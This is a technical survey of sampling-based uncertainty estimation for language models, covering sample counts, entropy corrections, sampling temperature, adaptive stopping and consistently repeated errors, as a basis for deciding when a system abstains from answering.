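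The trained judge may struggle to tell different wrong answers apart, because its training examples contrast correct answers with incorrect ones but never two different incorrect answers. If a model guesses "Chicago", "Paris" and "London" in reply to the same question, the judge has to separate three wrong answers. Hoche and colleagues report that it successfully groups identical wrong answers together. Separating different ones matters at least as much for abstaining, because the method is meant to detect scattered wrong answers.

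## How many samples are needed?

The number depends on what the samples are for. If a system needs an accurate estimate of how often the model would give an answer, for instance to show to users, it may need a hundred samples. If it only needs to rank questions so that it can abstain on the most doubtful tenth, five can be enough. A system with a fixed cut-off only needs to determine which side of it each question falls on, but that may take several hundred samples for a question very close to the cut-off.

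### Estimating agreement accurately

Suppose a model gives a particular answer with probability $p$, and a system draws $n$ independent samples. The share of samples with that answer will differ from $p$ by chance. The typical size of the difference is the standard error:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p=0.7$ and $n=10$, the standard error is 0.14. Seven matching samples are the most likely result, but nine or ten match 15% of the time, and five or fewer match another 15% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, so reducing it to 0.05 takes 84. Wei and colleagues achieved this with 100 samples per question, ten times the usual number in research on semantic entropy.

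The formula applies to an answer chosen before sampling. Vote share is the share of the most frequent answer in the sample, and chance partly determines which answer that is, so on average vote share overestimates the answer's true probability. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the vote share can never fall below 0.5, and with five samples it averages 0.69. Averaging over many questions reduces the random error but not this bias.

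| Samples | Standard error, $p=0.7$ | Chance that all samples give an answer with $p=0.7$ | The same, $p=0.95$ | Average vote share if two answers are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 34% | 86% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 17% | 77% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 3% | 60% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.1% | 36% | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.06 | under 0.1% | 8% | 0.56 |

Samples can also be unanimous by chance. If a model gives its main answer 70% of the time, three samples will all match that answer in about a third of cases. A rule of answering only when every sample agrees therefore gets stricter as the number of samples grows. With ten samples, it withholds almost all answers that the model gives 70% of the time, but also 40% of those it gives 95% of the time. Developers who change the number of samples also change the abstention rule, so they have to measure coverage and selective risk again.

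### Ranking questions

Sampling error does less harm when the system only needs to rank questions by vote share. Suppose a model gives its main answer with probability 0.9 on one question and 0.6 on another, and its other answers never repeat. The first question gets the higher vote share 79% of the time with three samples, 86% with five, 95% with ten and 99% with twenty, counting ties as half. Five samples therefore usually rank the two questions correctly, even though they give a poor estimate of either probability.

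Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, measured how the AUROC changes with the number of samples. They drew 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions from four datasets, using three open models, and then picked smaller sets of answers at random. These are the results for discrete semantic entropy with the oldest model, Llama 2 7B, averaged over the four datasets:

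| Samples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.784 | 0.794 |

A single sample always has an entropy of 0, so it can't rank anything. The second sample brought the largest gain and later ones added less, although the AUROC was still rising at eight samples. The pattern was similar for a newer Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, whose mean AUROC rose from 0.674 with two samples to 0.759 with five.

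In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues varied the number of samples from OPT and compared semantic entropy with an entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer. The gap between the two widened as the number of samples grew, on both TriviaQA and CoQA, which they attributed to semantic entropy's better handling of duplicates. They concluded that fewer than 20 samples are often sufficient. Manakul and colleagues' sentence checks also performed nearly as well with four samples as with 20.

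Small sample budgets produce many ties. Five samples can split in only seven ways, from all agreeing to all differing, so entropy has at most seven values and vote share has five. In Arana and colleagues' test, all five samples agreed for 421 of the 520 prompt-model pairs. A system meant to answer only the most reliable half would have had to choose among those 421 at random.

Drawing more samples breaks ties and reduces noise, but it cannot reveal errors that the model makes consistently.

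### Deciding on one side of a cut-off

If the system compares an answer's share with a cut-off $c$, the number of samples that puts $p$ two standard errors away from $c$ is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{4p(1-p)}{(p-c)^2}.$$

For a cut-off of 0.5 this gives:

| Probability of the main answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples needed | 3 | 8 | 21 | 96 | 396 |

The formula is rough for small numbers, but it shows how much the difficulty varies. No ordinary number of samples will settle the questions in the last two columns, but mistakes close to the cut-off do little harm. If correctness rises smoothly with the model's probability, an answer with a probability of 0.51 is hardly more likely to be right than one with 0.49.

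Mistakes about questions far from the cut-off do more harm, and extra samples help prevent them. Suppose a model guesses evenly among five wrong answers. By chance, one of those answers will get a majority of five samples 29% of the time, but a majority of ten samples only 3% of the time.

### Allowing for meanings that have not come up

With few samples, discrete semantic entropy is usually too low. Meanings that never came up add nothing to it, and chance makes the observed shares more uneven than the true ones. If the model has $K$ possible meanings to choose from, the average shortfall is approximately

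$$\frac{K-1}{2n}\ \text{nats}.$$

With two equally likely meanings and ten samples, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.05 nats, which is almost exact. With ten equally likely meanings, it gives 0.45, and the true shortfall is 0.53. The formula fails when the possible meanings greatly outnumber the samples. A model that guesses evenly among 365 birthdays has an entropy of 5.90 nats, but an estimate from ten samples can't exceed 2.30. The shortfall is therefore at least 3.60, while the formula gives 18.2, which is impossible because it is larger than the entropy itself.

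The shortfall is largest for the questions with the most possible answers, so scores at the top of the scale end up too close together. This does not necessarily change the order of the questions on average, but it is another reason a threshold chosen with 10 samples may be wrong for 20.

To correct the entropy, a system first needs some idea of what it has missed. The Good-Turing estimate, which ecologists use to allow for species they have not yet observed, relies on the meanings that came up exactly once. If there are $f_1$ of these among $n$ samples, then

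$$\text{estimated sample coverage}=1-\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Sample coverage is the share of the model's answer probability that belongs to meanings already seen. It can be estimated by setting aside each sample in turn and checking whether any of the others has the same meaning. The ten Olympic answers formed clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1. Paris and London each appeared only once, so neither has a match, while each of the other eight samples does. About two samples in ten therefore bring a new meaning, and the estimated sample coverage is 0.8. Under the invented probabilities given earlier for this question, the actual coverage is 0.84.

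The estimate is noisy with ten samples. If the London answer had also been Paris, no meaning would have come up exactly once, and the estimated sample coverage would have been 1.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, by McCabe and colleagues, defines sample coverage differently, as the fraction of all possible meanings that have appeared in the samples. It still uses the Good-Turing formula, which estimates the total probability of those meanings. The fraction and the probability are equal if all meanings are equally likely, but otherwise they can differ widely. For example, if the samples contain four cities with a total probability of 0.8, and 20 unseen cities share the other 0.2, the samples cover 80% of the probability but only 4 of 24 meanings, or 17%.

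This matters for their first corrected score, which estimates the total number of meanings by dividing the number seen by the estimated sample coverage. For the Olympic question, that gives $4/0.8=5$. If there were 20 unseen cities, the real number would be 24, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a score than as a count.

The second correction, which the ecologists Chao and Shen proposed in 2003, applies to the entropy. If $\hat p_k$ is the share of samples in cluster $k$ and $\hat C$ is the estimated sample coverage, then

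$$\hat H=-\sum_k\frac{\hat C\hat p_k\ln(\hat C\hat p_k)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_k)^n}.$$

Multiplying by $\hat C$ lowers the observed shares to leave room for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that probability would come up at least once, so dividing by it gives extra weight to rare meanings to make up for the unseen ones. For the Olympic answers, the entropy rises from 1.09 to 1.42 nats, and a system with a threshold of 1.2 would switch from answering to abstaining. Whether 1.42 is closer to the true entropy depends on how the unseen answers divide the remaining probability. If the missing 0.16 in the invented probabilities belongs to four more cities with 0.04 each, the true entropy is 1.41. If it all belongs to one city, the true entropy is 1.19 and the correction overshoots.

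When all the samples differ, the estimated sample coverage is 0, so the Good-Turing estimate of the number of meanings is undefined. In those cases, McCabe and colleagues use the fractional count of meanings, computed from graded similarities between answers. Otherwise, they use the larger of that count and the Good-Turing estimate. They call the result the hybrid estimate and also use it in place of Good-Turing to correct the entropy.

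### How well do the corrections work?

To test the corrections, McCabe and colleagues sampled five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. The questions came from HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0, BioASQ and a new set of 131 questions called POTATO. POTATO questions have several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". Nobody knows a model's true entropy, so the reference was semantic entropy computed with token probabilities from 100 samples. These are the mean squared errors of estimates from ten samples, averaged over the five models:

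| Dataset | Discrete semantic entropy | Chao-Shen correction | Hybrid correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid correction had the lowest error for every model on every dataset. Compared with the uncorrected entropy, it reduced the squared error by about a third on HotpotQA and by more than half on BioASQ.

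The reference is imperfect because 100 samples can also miss meanings, but the authors show that each further batch of ten was adding little information well before the hundredth sample. Semantic entropy computed with token probabilities had almost the same downward bias as the discrete form.

The hybrid correction can also overshoot. On three POTATO questions, the largest Gemma model almost always gave the same answer, but a very rare second answer appeared by chance among the first ten samples, and the correction then allowed for more answers like it.

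When the equivalence judge wrongly puts equivalent answers in separate clusters, the error can partly cancel the bias or outweigh it. The experiments kept the clusters fixed, so they did not measure this effect.

A better estimate of entropy need not be better at detecting wrong answers. For that test, McCabe and colleagues compared the AUROCs of 11 scores on three datasets and worked out which overall ranks each score could plausibly have:

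| Score | Plausible rank |
|---|---|
| Fractional count of meanings | 1–3 |
| Kernel language entropy | 1–3 |
| Number of meanings, hybrid estimate | 1–4 |
| Entropy of the ungrouped answers, with token probabilities | 3–4 |
| Entropy with the hybrid correction | 4–5 |
| Semantic nearest-neighbour entropy | 6 |
| Number of meanings seen | 7–11 |
| Number of meanings, Good-Turing estimate | 7–11 |
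| Discrete semantic entropy | 7–11 |
| Entropy with the Chao-Shen correction | 7–11 |
| Semantic entropy with token probabilities | 7–11 |

So a well-chosen estimate of the number of meanings can perform about as well as much more complicated scores. But the benefit doesn't seem to come from allowing for unseen meanings. The Good-Turing estimate allows for them and ranked no better than the plain count. The Chao-Shen correction reduced the error in the entropy for every model and dataset, yet it ranked no better than the uncorrected entropy. Graded similarity between answers is a more likely explanation, because all three scores that might be the best use it, and the fractional count doesn't estimate unseen meanings.

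Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. The entropy of ungrouped answers ranked above semantic entropy here, but well below it in Farquhar and colleagues' earlier tests. Developers should check the ranking on their own questions before relying on it.

### A Bayesian estimate of entropy

Five identical samples and ten identical samples both give a discrete semantic entropy of 0, although ten are stronger evidence that the model would keep repeating the answer. Ciosek and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate that reflects this difference. They start with a prior over the probabilities of the possible meanings, update it with the number of samples that have each meaning, and average the entropy over the updated distribution. With two possible meanings and their chosen prior, the expected entropy is 0.23 nats after five identical samples and 0.15 after ten.

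In practice, the number of possible meanings is unknown. One method uses 200 training questions per dataset to learn how this number varies, then averages over the numbers consistent with the samples. It also uses the probabilities of the sampled strings. If a model returns "It's Paris" with probability 0.6, all the ways of saying Paris must together have a probability of at least 0.6.

The estimate also has a variance, which indicates whether another sample would be useful. The adaptive version keeps sampling until the variance falls to a chosen level, so questions with uncertain entropy get more samples. (The printed stopping rule reverses the inequality, but the explanation beside it makes the intended rule clear.) On average, the adaptive version reached the same AUROC as existing estimates of semantic entropy with 59% as many samples.

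With a fixed budget, the method's advantage over discrete semantic entropy was largest with very few samples. For Llama 2, its mean AUROC with two samples was 0.76, compared with 0.68 for discrete semantic entropy. With eight samples, the scores were 0.81 and 0.79. The method scored 0.71 even with one sample, because the probability of a single string carries information about the entropy.

This version cannot be used with a black-box model. A simpler version of the estimate needs only the counts, but Ciosek and colleagues say the string probabilities were key to their good results. The 41% saving is therefore not a reliable guide to what someone with only the text could save.

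### Stopping once the answer is clear

Vote counts alone can also determine when to stop. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed adaptive consistency, which draws one sample at a time and checks whether the leading answer is safely ahead. If the two leading answers have $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes, the rule starts from a uniform prior and calculates the probability that the leader really is the more likely of the two:

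$$P=\int_{0.5}^{1}\text{Beta}(\theta;\,v_1+1,\,v_2+1)\,d\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the leader's share of the two answers' combined probability. The system stops when $P$ exceeds 0.95, or after 40 samples. Four votes to none are enough, with $P=0.97$. The leader needs six votes if the runner-up has one, and eight if the runner-up has two. The Olympic question, with six votes for St. Louis and two for Chicago, has $P=0.91$, so the system would draw an eleventh sample.

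Across 17 reasoning and coding datasets, adaptive sampling used 3.3 times fewer samples on average than taking a fixed number, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed an average of ten samples instead of 40. The weaker Vicuna-13B needed 21.7, presumably because its answers varied more.

*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between solutions written as reasoning and solutions written as programs, and can stop early when the two kinds agree. It still uses the same Beta test as well, so that it can stop if one answer dominates among only one kind of solution. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) analyses count-based stopping rules more generally, also to find the model's most likely answer.

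An answer can have a clear lead but too small a share of the votes to be shown. Suppose one answer has eight votes, another has two, and ten more have one each. The lead is large enough for adaptive consistency to stop sampling, but the leading answer's vote share is only 0.4, so a system with a cut-off of 0.5 should abstain.

The rule can also stop too early when the first few samples agree by chance. If a model is evenly split between two answers, its first four samples are all the same 12.5% of the time, and the system then stops with a vote share of 1. The resulting answer is no less accurate than one chosen by tossing a coin between the two. But a system that uses the vote share to decide whether to abstain will treat the model as certain when it is evenly split.

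A safer approach is to set a maximum number of samples and stop early only when the remaining samples can't change the decision. Suppose a system allows ten samples and shows an answer only if at least six of them agree. It can stop as soon as six agree, or as soon as no answer can still reach six. If the model gives the same answer with probability 0.9 on each sample, the system needs fewer than seven samples on average. If every sample gives a different answer, it stops after six.

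Requiring unanimity reduces sampling even further on doubtful questions, because the system can abstain at the first disagreement. When answers vary widely, the first disagreement usually appears with the second sample. Questions on which all the answers agree still need the full number of samples.

Early stopping makes scores harder to compare, because an entropy of 0 after four samples is weaker evidence than after ten. A system that stops early should keep its decision to answer or abstain, but not use the score to rank that question against others.

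### What 3, 5, 10 and 20 samples can support

If all $n$ samples agree, a 95% lower confidence limit for the probability of that answer is $0.05^{1/n}$. Any lower probability would produce unanimous agreement on that answer less than 5% of the time.

| Samples | Ways the samples can split | Lower limit on the answer's probability if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 42 | 0.74 |
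| 20 | 627 | 0.86 |

Three samples can catch a model that guesses differently almost every time, and in Ciosek and colleagues' tests, discrete semantic entropy achieved a large part of its ranking ability with three. But three matching answers are weak evidence, because a model that gives other answers more than half the time can still produce them. Three samples suit a system that abstains on any disagreement and can tolerate some wrong answers.

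If five samples all agree, their answer likely has most of the model's probability. Five samples are a reasonable choice when a single rule, such as requiring all five to agree, gives acceptable coverage and selective risk on test questions. They are too few for fine adjustments to coverage, because so many questions have the same agreement score.

Ten samples are the best-supported default for short answers. McCabe and colleagues call ten a typical number, and many published comparisons used it. With ten samples, scattered guesses are also unlikely to produce a majority by chance. The corrected entropies can be worth computing at this size if the entropy itself matters, but a system that only ranks questions may gain more from a score that uses graded similarities.

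Going from ten samples to 20 helps mainly with questions moderately close to the cut-off, such as when an answer has a probability of 0.7 and the cut-off is 0.5. The results here give little reason to expect a large gain in AUROC. For reasoning models, any gain also has to be weighed against the cost of the extra samples, and Del and colleagues' curves help with that judgement. Even with 20 samples, the standard error of an answer's share can be as high as 0.11. A system that shows users a probability of being correct should therefore use the accuracy that answers with similar vote shares had on test questions, measured with the same number of samples, rather than the raw vote share.

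## How does sampling temperature change the signal?

A language model computes a number called a logit for every token that could come next. The decoding software divides the logits by the temperature $T$ and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. This has the same effect as raising each token's probability at temperature 1 to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. As $T$ approaches 0, the likeliest token takes all the probability, which is greedy decoding.

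Suppose a question has four possible answers of one token each:

| Temperature | Probabilities of the four answers | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86, 0.10, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.48, 0.23, 0.15, 0.15 | 1.25 |

The temperature differs between rows, but what the model has learned does not. Even so, with many samples and a vote-share cut-off of 0.5, a system would answer at the two lower temperatures and abstain at 1.5. With an entropy cut-off of 1.0, it would answer only at temperature 0.5. Developers who change the temperature therefore have to choose the cut-off again.

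Other decoding settings also affect agreement. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With a top-p of 0.7, only the two leading answers in the example remain. At temperature 1, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy falls from 1.09 to 0.56. Even at temperature 1.5, it is only 0.63. *Generating with Confidence* used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 for LLaMA 2, but set both to 1 for its other models, so a given level of agreement does not mean the same thing for all of them.

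### What temperature can and cannot change

If every question has two possible one-token answers, temperature cannot change how vote share ranks the questions, given unlimited samples. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the odds of the leading answer to the power $1/T$, which changes the vote shares but keeps them in the same order. A cut-off of 0.8 at temperature 1 is therefore equivalent to 0.94 at temperature 0.5 or 0.72 at temperature 1.5.

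When some questions have more than two possible answers, changing the temperature can change how the questions rank by agreement. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model splits 0.55 to 0.45 between two answers to question A. On question B, it gives one answer with probability 0.5 and ten others with probability 0.05 each.

| Temperature | Vote share of the top answer, A | Vote share of the top answer, B |
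|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

A low temperature nearly eliminates B's ten minor answers but barely separates A's two close rivals. The entropy ranking of A and B also reverses between temperatures 0.5 and 1. Which ranking is better depends on whether a close rival or a long tail of minor answers is the stronger sign of an error, which has to be tested on questions with known answers.

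When answers are longer than one token, lowering the temperature can change which answer is most common, because the software applies the temperature to each token separately and not to the whole answer. Suppose a model asked to name an inventor begins with "John" 60% of the time and "Mary" 40%. After "John" it continues with "Smith" or "Brown" equally often, and after "Mary" always with "Jones". At temperature 1, Mary Jones is the most common answer, with 40% of samples against 30% for each of the others. At temperature 0.5, "John" rises to 69%, so Mary Jones drops to 31%, behind John Smith and John Brown at 35% each. If the temperature applied to whole answers, Mary Jones would rise to 47%.

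High temperatures can also scatter answers that the model would otherwise get right. Suppose a solution has 20 critical tokens, such as digits in a calculation, and at each one the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.98 and a single wrong token 0.02. The chance of getting all 20 right is 99% at temperature 0.5, 67% at 1 and 24% at 1.5. The disagreement at 1.5 comes mostly from the sampling rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge. *Control the Temperature* attributes the loss of accuracy at high temperatures to wrong continuations at these sensitive positions. It proposes estimating the risk at each position and switching between greedy and high-temperature sampling accordingly.

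If the temperature is too low, the samples agree too often. In the first example, the chance that all ten samples give the leading answer is 21% at temperature 0.5 and 0.6% at temperature 1. At low temperatures, more questions tie at full agreement, so a small number of samples ranks the questions less finely. *Generating with Confidence* expects sampling-based methods not to work at all at very low temperatures.

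### Is there a best temperature?

In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT on TriviaQA and found that as the temperature rose, the sampled answers overlapped less in wording but were also less often correct. Semantic entropy and an entropy that ignores meaning both had their highest AUROC at a temperature of 0.5. They pointed out that earlier work had sampled at 1.0, which would have weakened the baselines. OPT is an old model, and both scores used token probabilities, so the result is no reason to choose 0.5 for a black-box model today.

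In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) settled on a temperature of 0.7 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. Their published temperature curves are for a score that weights agreement by verbalized confidence, the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. They sampled five answers, each with a stated confidence, then divided the total confidence of the answers that matched the majority by the total for all five.

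If all five stated confidences are equal, that score is exactly the vote share. On GSM8K, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% when asked only once, so it had little room to vary. The curves are therefore some guide to vote share too, at least on that dataset. AUROC typically rose as the temperature increased from 0.1–0.3 towards about 0.7, but the best temperature differed among the four datasets. Above about 0.7, calibration often stopped improving or got worse. Hobelsberger and colleagues concluded that no single temperature was best for every task and measure.

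Two studies of related signals give similar advice, with varying support. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the probability of a moderation label from repeated samples and reports that temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 worked best. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) finds that a model is more often right when the entropy of its sampled answers falls steadily as it reasons. The gap in accuracy was 23.1 percentage points at temperature 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. The paper's explanation is that low temperatures understate uncertainty and high ones add noise, but the gaps do not peak in the middle as that would suggest. With 300 problems, each gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so much of the difference between temperatures could be chance.

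The most direct recent evidence comes from Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*. Before testing their own method, they measured how well discrete semantic entropy detected wrong answers from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are the AUROCs at three temperatures, with nine samples per question at 0.8 and 1.0 and twelve at 1.2:

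| Model and dataset | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.767 | 0.726 |
| Qwen2.5, SQuAD | 0.692 | 0.646 | 0.689 |
| Qwen2.5, NQ-Open | 0.715 | 0.723 | 0.676 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.753 | 0.723 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.708 | 0.679 | 0.702 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.657 | 0.690 | 0.680 |
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 0.778 | 0.753 | 0.744 |
| Llama 3, SQuAD | 0.705 | 0.702 | 0.714 |
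| Llama 3, NQ-Open | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| Mean | 0.712 | 0.710 | 0.704 |

Each temperature performed best in at least one comparison, and their average results were almost the same. A value between 0.7 and 1 is a sensible starting point for short answers. Tuning the temperature further is worthwhile only with enough labelled questions to tell a real difference from noise.

### Scoring an answer from a different temperature

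Researchers commonly draw the samples at a temperature near 1 but take the answer they grade from a separate run near 0. Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and 0.1, and Li and colleagues used 0.8 and 0.05. The samples need a higher temperature so that they can vary, while an answer from a low temperature is usually more accurate. But using two temperatures means that the agreement score describes a different distribution from the one that produced the answer.

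Agreement among samples at temperature 1 can understate or overstate the reliability of an answer drawn near temperature 0. In the example with 20 critical tokens, an answer drawn near temperature 0 would almost certainly contain no slip, while about a third of the samples at temperature 1 would. The samples make the answer look less reliable than it is, so the system may abstain needlessly. In the inventor example, the most common answer at temperature 1 is Mary Jones, but a run near temperature 0 would nearly always give one of the Johns, which appears in fewer samples.

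Choosing the threshold based on whether low-temperature answers to test questions are correct accounts for the average gap between the two temperatures, but it doesn't help with individual questions where the two runs favour different answers. For those, the system still has to check that the samples support the answer it shows.

### Mixing temperatures

A system can sample at several temperatures instead of one. In *SIMBA UQ*, Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) drew five samples at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. They scored only the 15 answers from the three lowest temperatures, because those were more accurate. They used the other 15 only for comparison, so the system would never show a high-temperature answer.

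Bhattacharjya and colleagues measured the similarity of two answers as the number of words they shared divided by the number of distinct words across both. The simplest confidence score was an answer's average similarity to the other samples. They also trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on half the questions to predict correctness from all the separate similarities.

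| Dataset and model | AUROC, average similarity | AUROC, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| CoQA, Granite 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| SamSum (summaries), Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| SamSum (summaries), Granite 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Spider (database queries), Code Llama 34B | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Spider (database queries), Granite 34B Code | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The large gains on CoQA may reflect knowledge less than they appear to. An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference, and Llama 3.3 70B got only 37% right even when the classifier picked the best answer to each question. The much weaker OPT got 82.3% on CoQA in Kuhn and colleagues' study, which required less overlap. The stricter grading probably rejected many correct but wordy answers, and the classifier may partly have learned to recognise short ones. Both scores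 in the table use the same 30 samples, so the comparison measures the value of the classifier, not the value of mixing temperatures.

*Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that varies the temperature across samples. It reports that the method performed statistically on par with the best fixed temperature found by tuning, which takes a lot of computation. Mixing temperatures therefore suits developers who have no labelled questions to tune on, though it offers no clear advantage over a well-chosen single temperature.

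*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025), which samples programs in a formal logic language, spreads its samples over more temperatures by giving each sample its own. This is meant to avoid the many near-duplicates produced by repeated sampling at a few fixed temperatures, and to capture the levels of variety in between. Its schedules can also concentrate samples around the middle temperatures or towards the low end.

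When samples come from several temperatures, the vote share is an average of the shares at each temperature. With equal numbers of samples at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the leading answer in the four-answer example would get about 0.65 of the votes, slightly more than its 0.6 at temperature 1. Because the share depends on the mix of temperatures, changing the mix requires a new cut-off. Bhattacharjya and colleagues likewise expect their trained scores to work best when samples are drawn the same way in training and in use.

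### Rewording the question or steering the answer

Sampling at a nonzero temperature draws varied answers from one distribution, which rewording the question can change. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) calls these two approaches direct sampling and perturbation-based sampling. For example, a model might nearly always answer "Chicago" to "Which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics?" but "St. Louis" to "In which city did the 1904 Summer Olympics take place?" Ten samples from either wording would nearly all agree, making the model look confident, but five from each would split between the two cities. Rewording also works at temperature 0, where repeated sampling of one prompt gives little or no variation.

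But the rewording must not change which answers are correct. A model could also answer "Where were the 1904 Summer Olympics held?" with "Missouri" or "Washington University", which an equivalence judge could mistake for disagreement.

A third approach searches for answers with different meanings instead of waiting for them to come up by chance. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) starts from one answer and uses an NLI model to find the tokens that matter most to its meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "Einstein" changes the meaning, while replacing "proposed" with "introduced" barely does. The method swaps in a token that changes the meaning and to which the language model assigns a high probability, then has the model generate the rest of the answer.

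Deliberately looking for different answers would make every question seem uncertain, so the method weights each new answer by the probability of the token it swapped in. Someone with only the text could ask for "a different answer", but would have no token probabilities to correct with. A model that normally answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France would then name other cities, and its answers would look like guesses.

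Even with the correction, more variety did not always help. On CoQA, ten steered answers contained 74% more meanings than ten ordinary samples at the best of several temperatures, but with the 30-billion-parameter OPT, the AUROC was 0.768 with steering and 0.767 without. Steering raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.840 on TriviaQA and from 0.864 to 0.927 on TruthfulQA, a dataset with full-sentence answers.

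### When the provider controls the temperature

Some hosted models do not let developers set the temperature. Developers must then sample at the provider's setting and cannot draw a separate low-temperature answer to show the user, so the most common sampled answer is the natural substitute. They can still reword the question and use questions with known answers to choose a cut-off for abstaining, because neither requires knowing the temperature.

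The cut-off will stop being valid if the provider changes the temperature setting or the model. Developers can check for this by asking a fixed set of test questions at regular intervals. If average agreement on those questions changes noticeably, they should measure selective risk and coverage again.

### Training a model to vary its mistakes

If a model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong answer, its samples will mostly agree at any reasonable temperature. When Li and colleagues drew ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, all ten were identical for about 12% of the wrong answers. They tried to reduce this share by training the model further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning).

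One version trains the model on several wordings of the correct answer to each question. Another uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one output over another, in this case a list of varied wordings over a list of near-copies. In both versions all the wordings have the same meaning, so the training encourages the model to vary its phrasing without changing the facts.

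Wrong answers nevertheless became more varied in meaning. Before training, one model answered "Orange" nine times when asked what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50 (the correct answer is white). After training, it gave several wrong colour schemes, including deep blue, black and gold, and silver and blue. On a question about which substance yields oxygen and hydrogen by electrolysis, the wording varied much more after training, but every answer still referred to water.

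| Training | Mean AUROC over the nine pairs of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| None | 0.712 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one wording per answer | 0.736 |
| Several wordings per answer | 0.749 |
| Preference for varied lists | 0.746 |
| Both kinds of variety training | 0.761 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about half of the combined method's gain, so variety explains only part of it. The combined method also lowered the models' accuracy on TriviaQA by 4.8 to 8.3 percentage points. Preference training alone raised AUROC less but left accuracy about the same or slightly higher, so it may be better for a system that has to answer questions as well as decline them.

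Only someone who can train the model can use this method directly. Others might try answering with the original model and measuring entropy on a fine-tuned copy. When Li and colleagues tested this, the copy's entropy predicted the original's errors better than the original's entropy did in four of the nine cases, including all three with Qwen2.5. It predicted them worse in the other five.

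## When does agreement mislead?

Agreement can mislead an abstaining system in two ways. A model may repeat the same wrong answer in every sample, so the system returns that answer. Its answers may also vary because the question is ambiguous or has several right answers, so the system abstains even though the model could have answered correctly. Drawing more samples fixes neither problem, because both come from the model's distribution of answers.

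### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, defined the first problem precisely. When a model's greedy answer to a question was wrong, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if an NLI model classified all 16 answers as equivalent, and inconsistent otherwise.

They counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors for nine open models on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Five were Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four were Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

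Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the errors that remain as models get larger. Suppose a small model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong and a larger one gets 200 wrong, with 100 self-consistent errors each. A system that abstains on any disagreement could catch up to 80% of the small model's errors but at most half of the larger model's. With either model, it would still show about 100 wrong answers.

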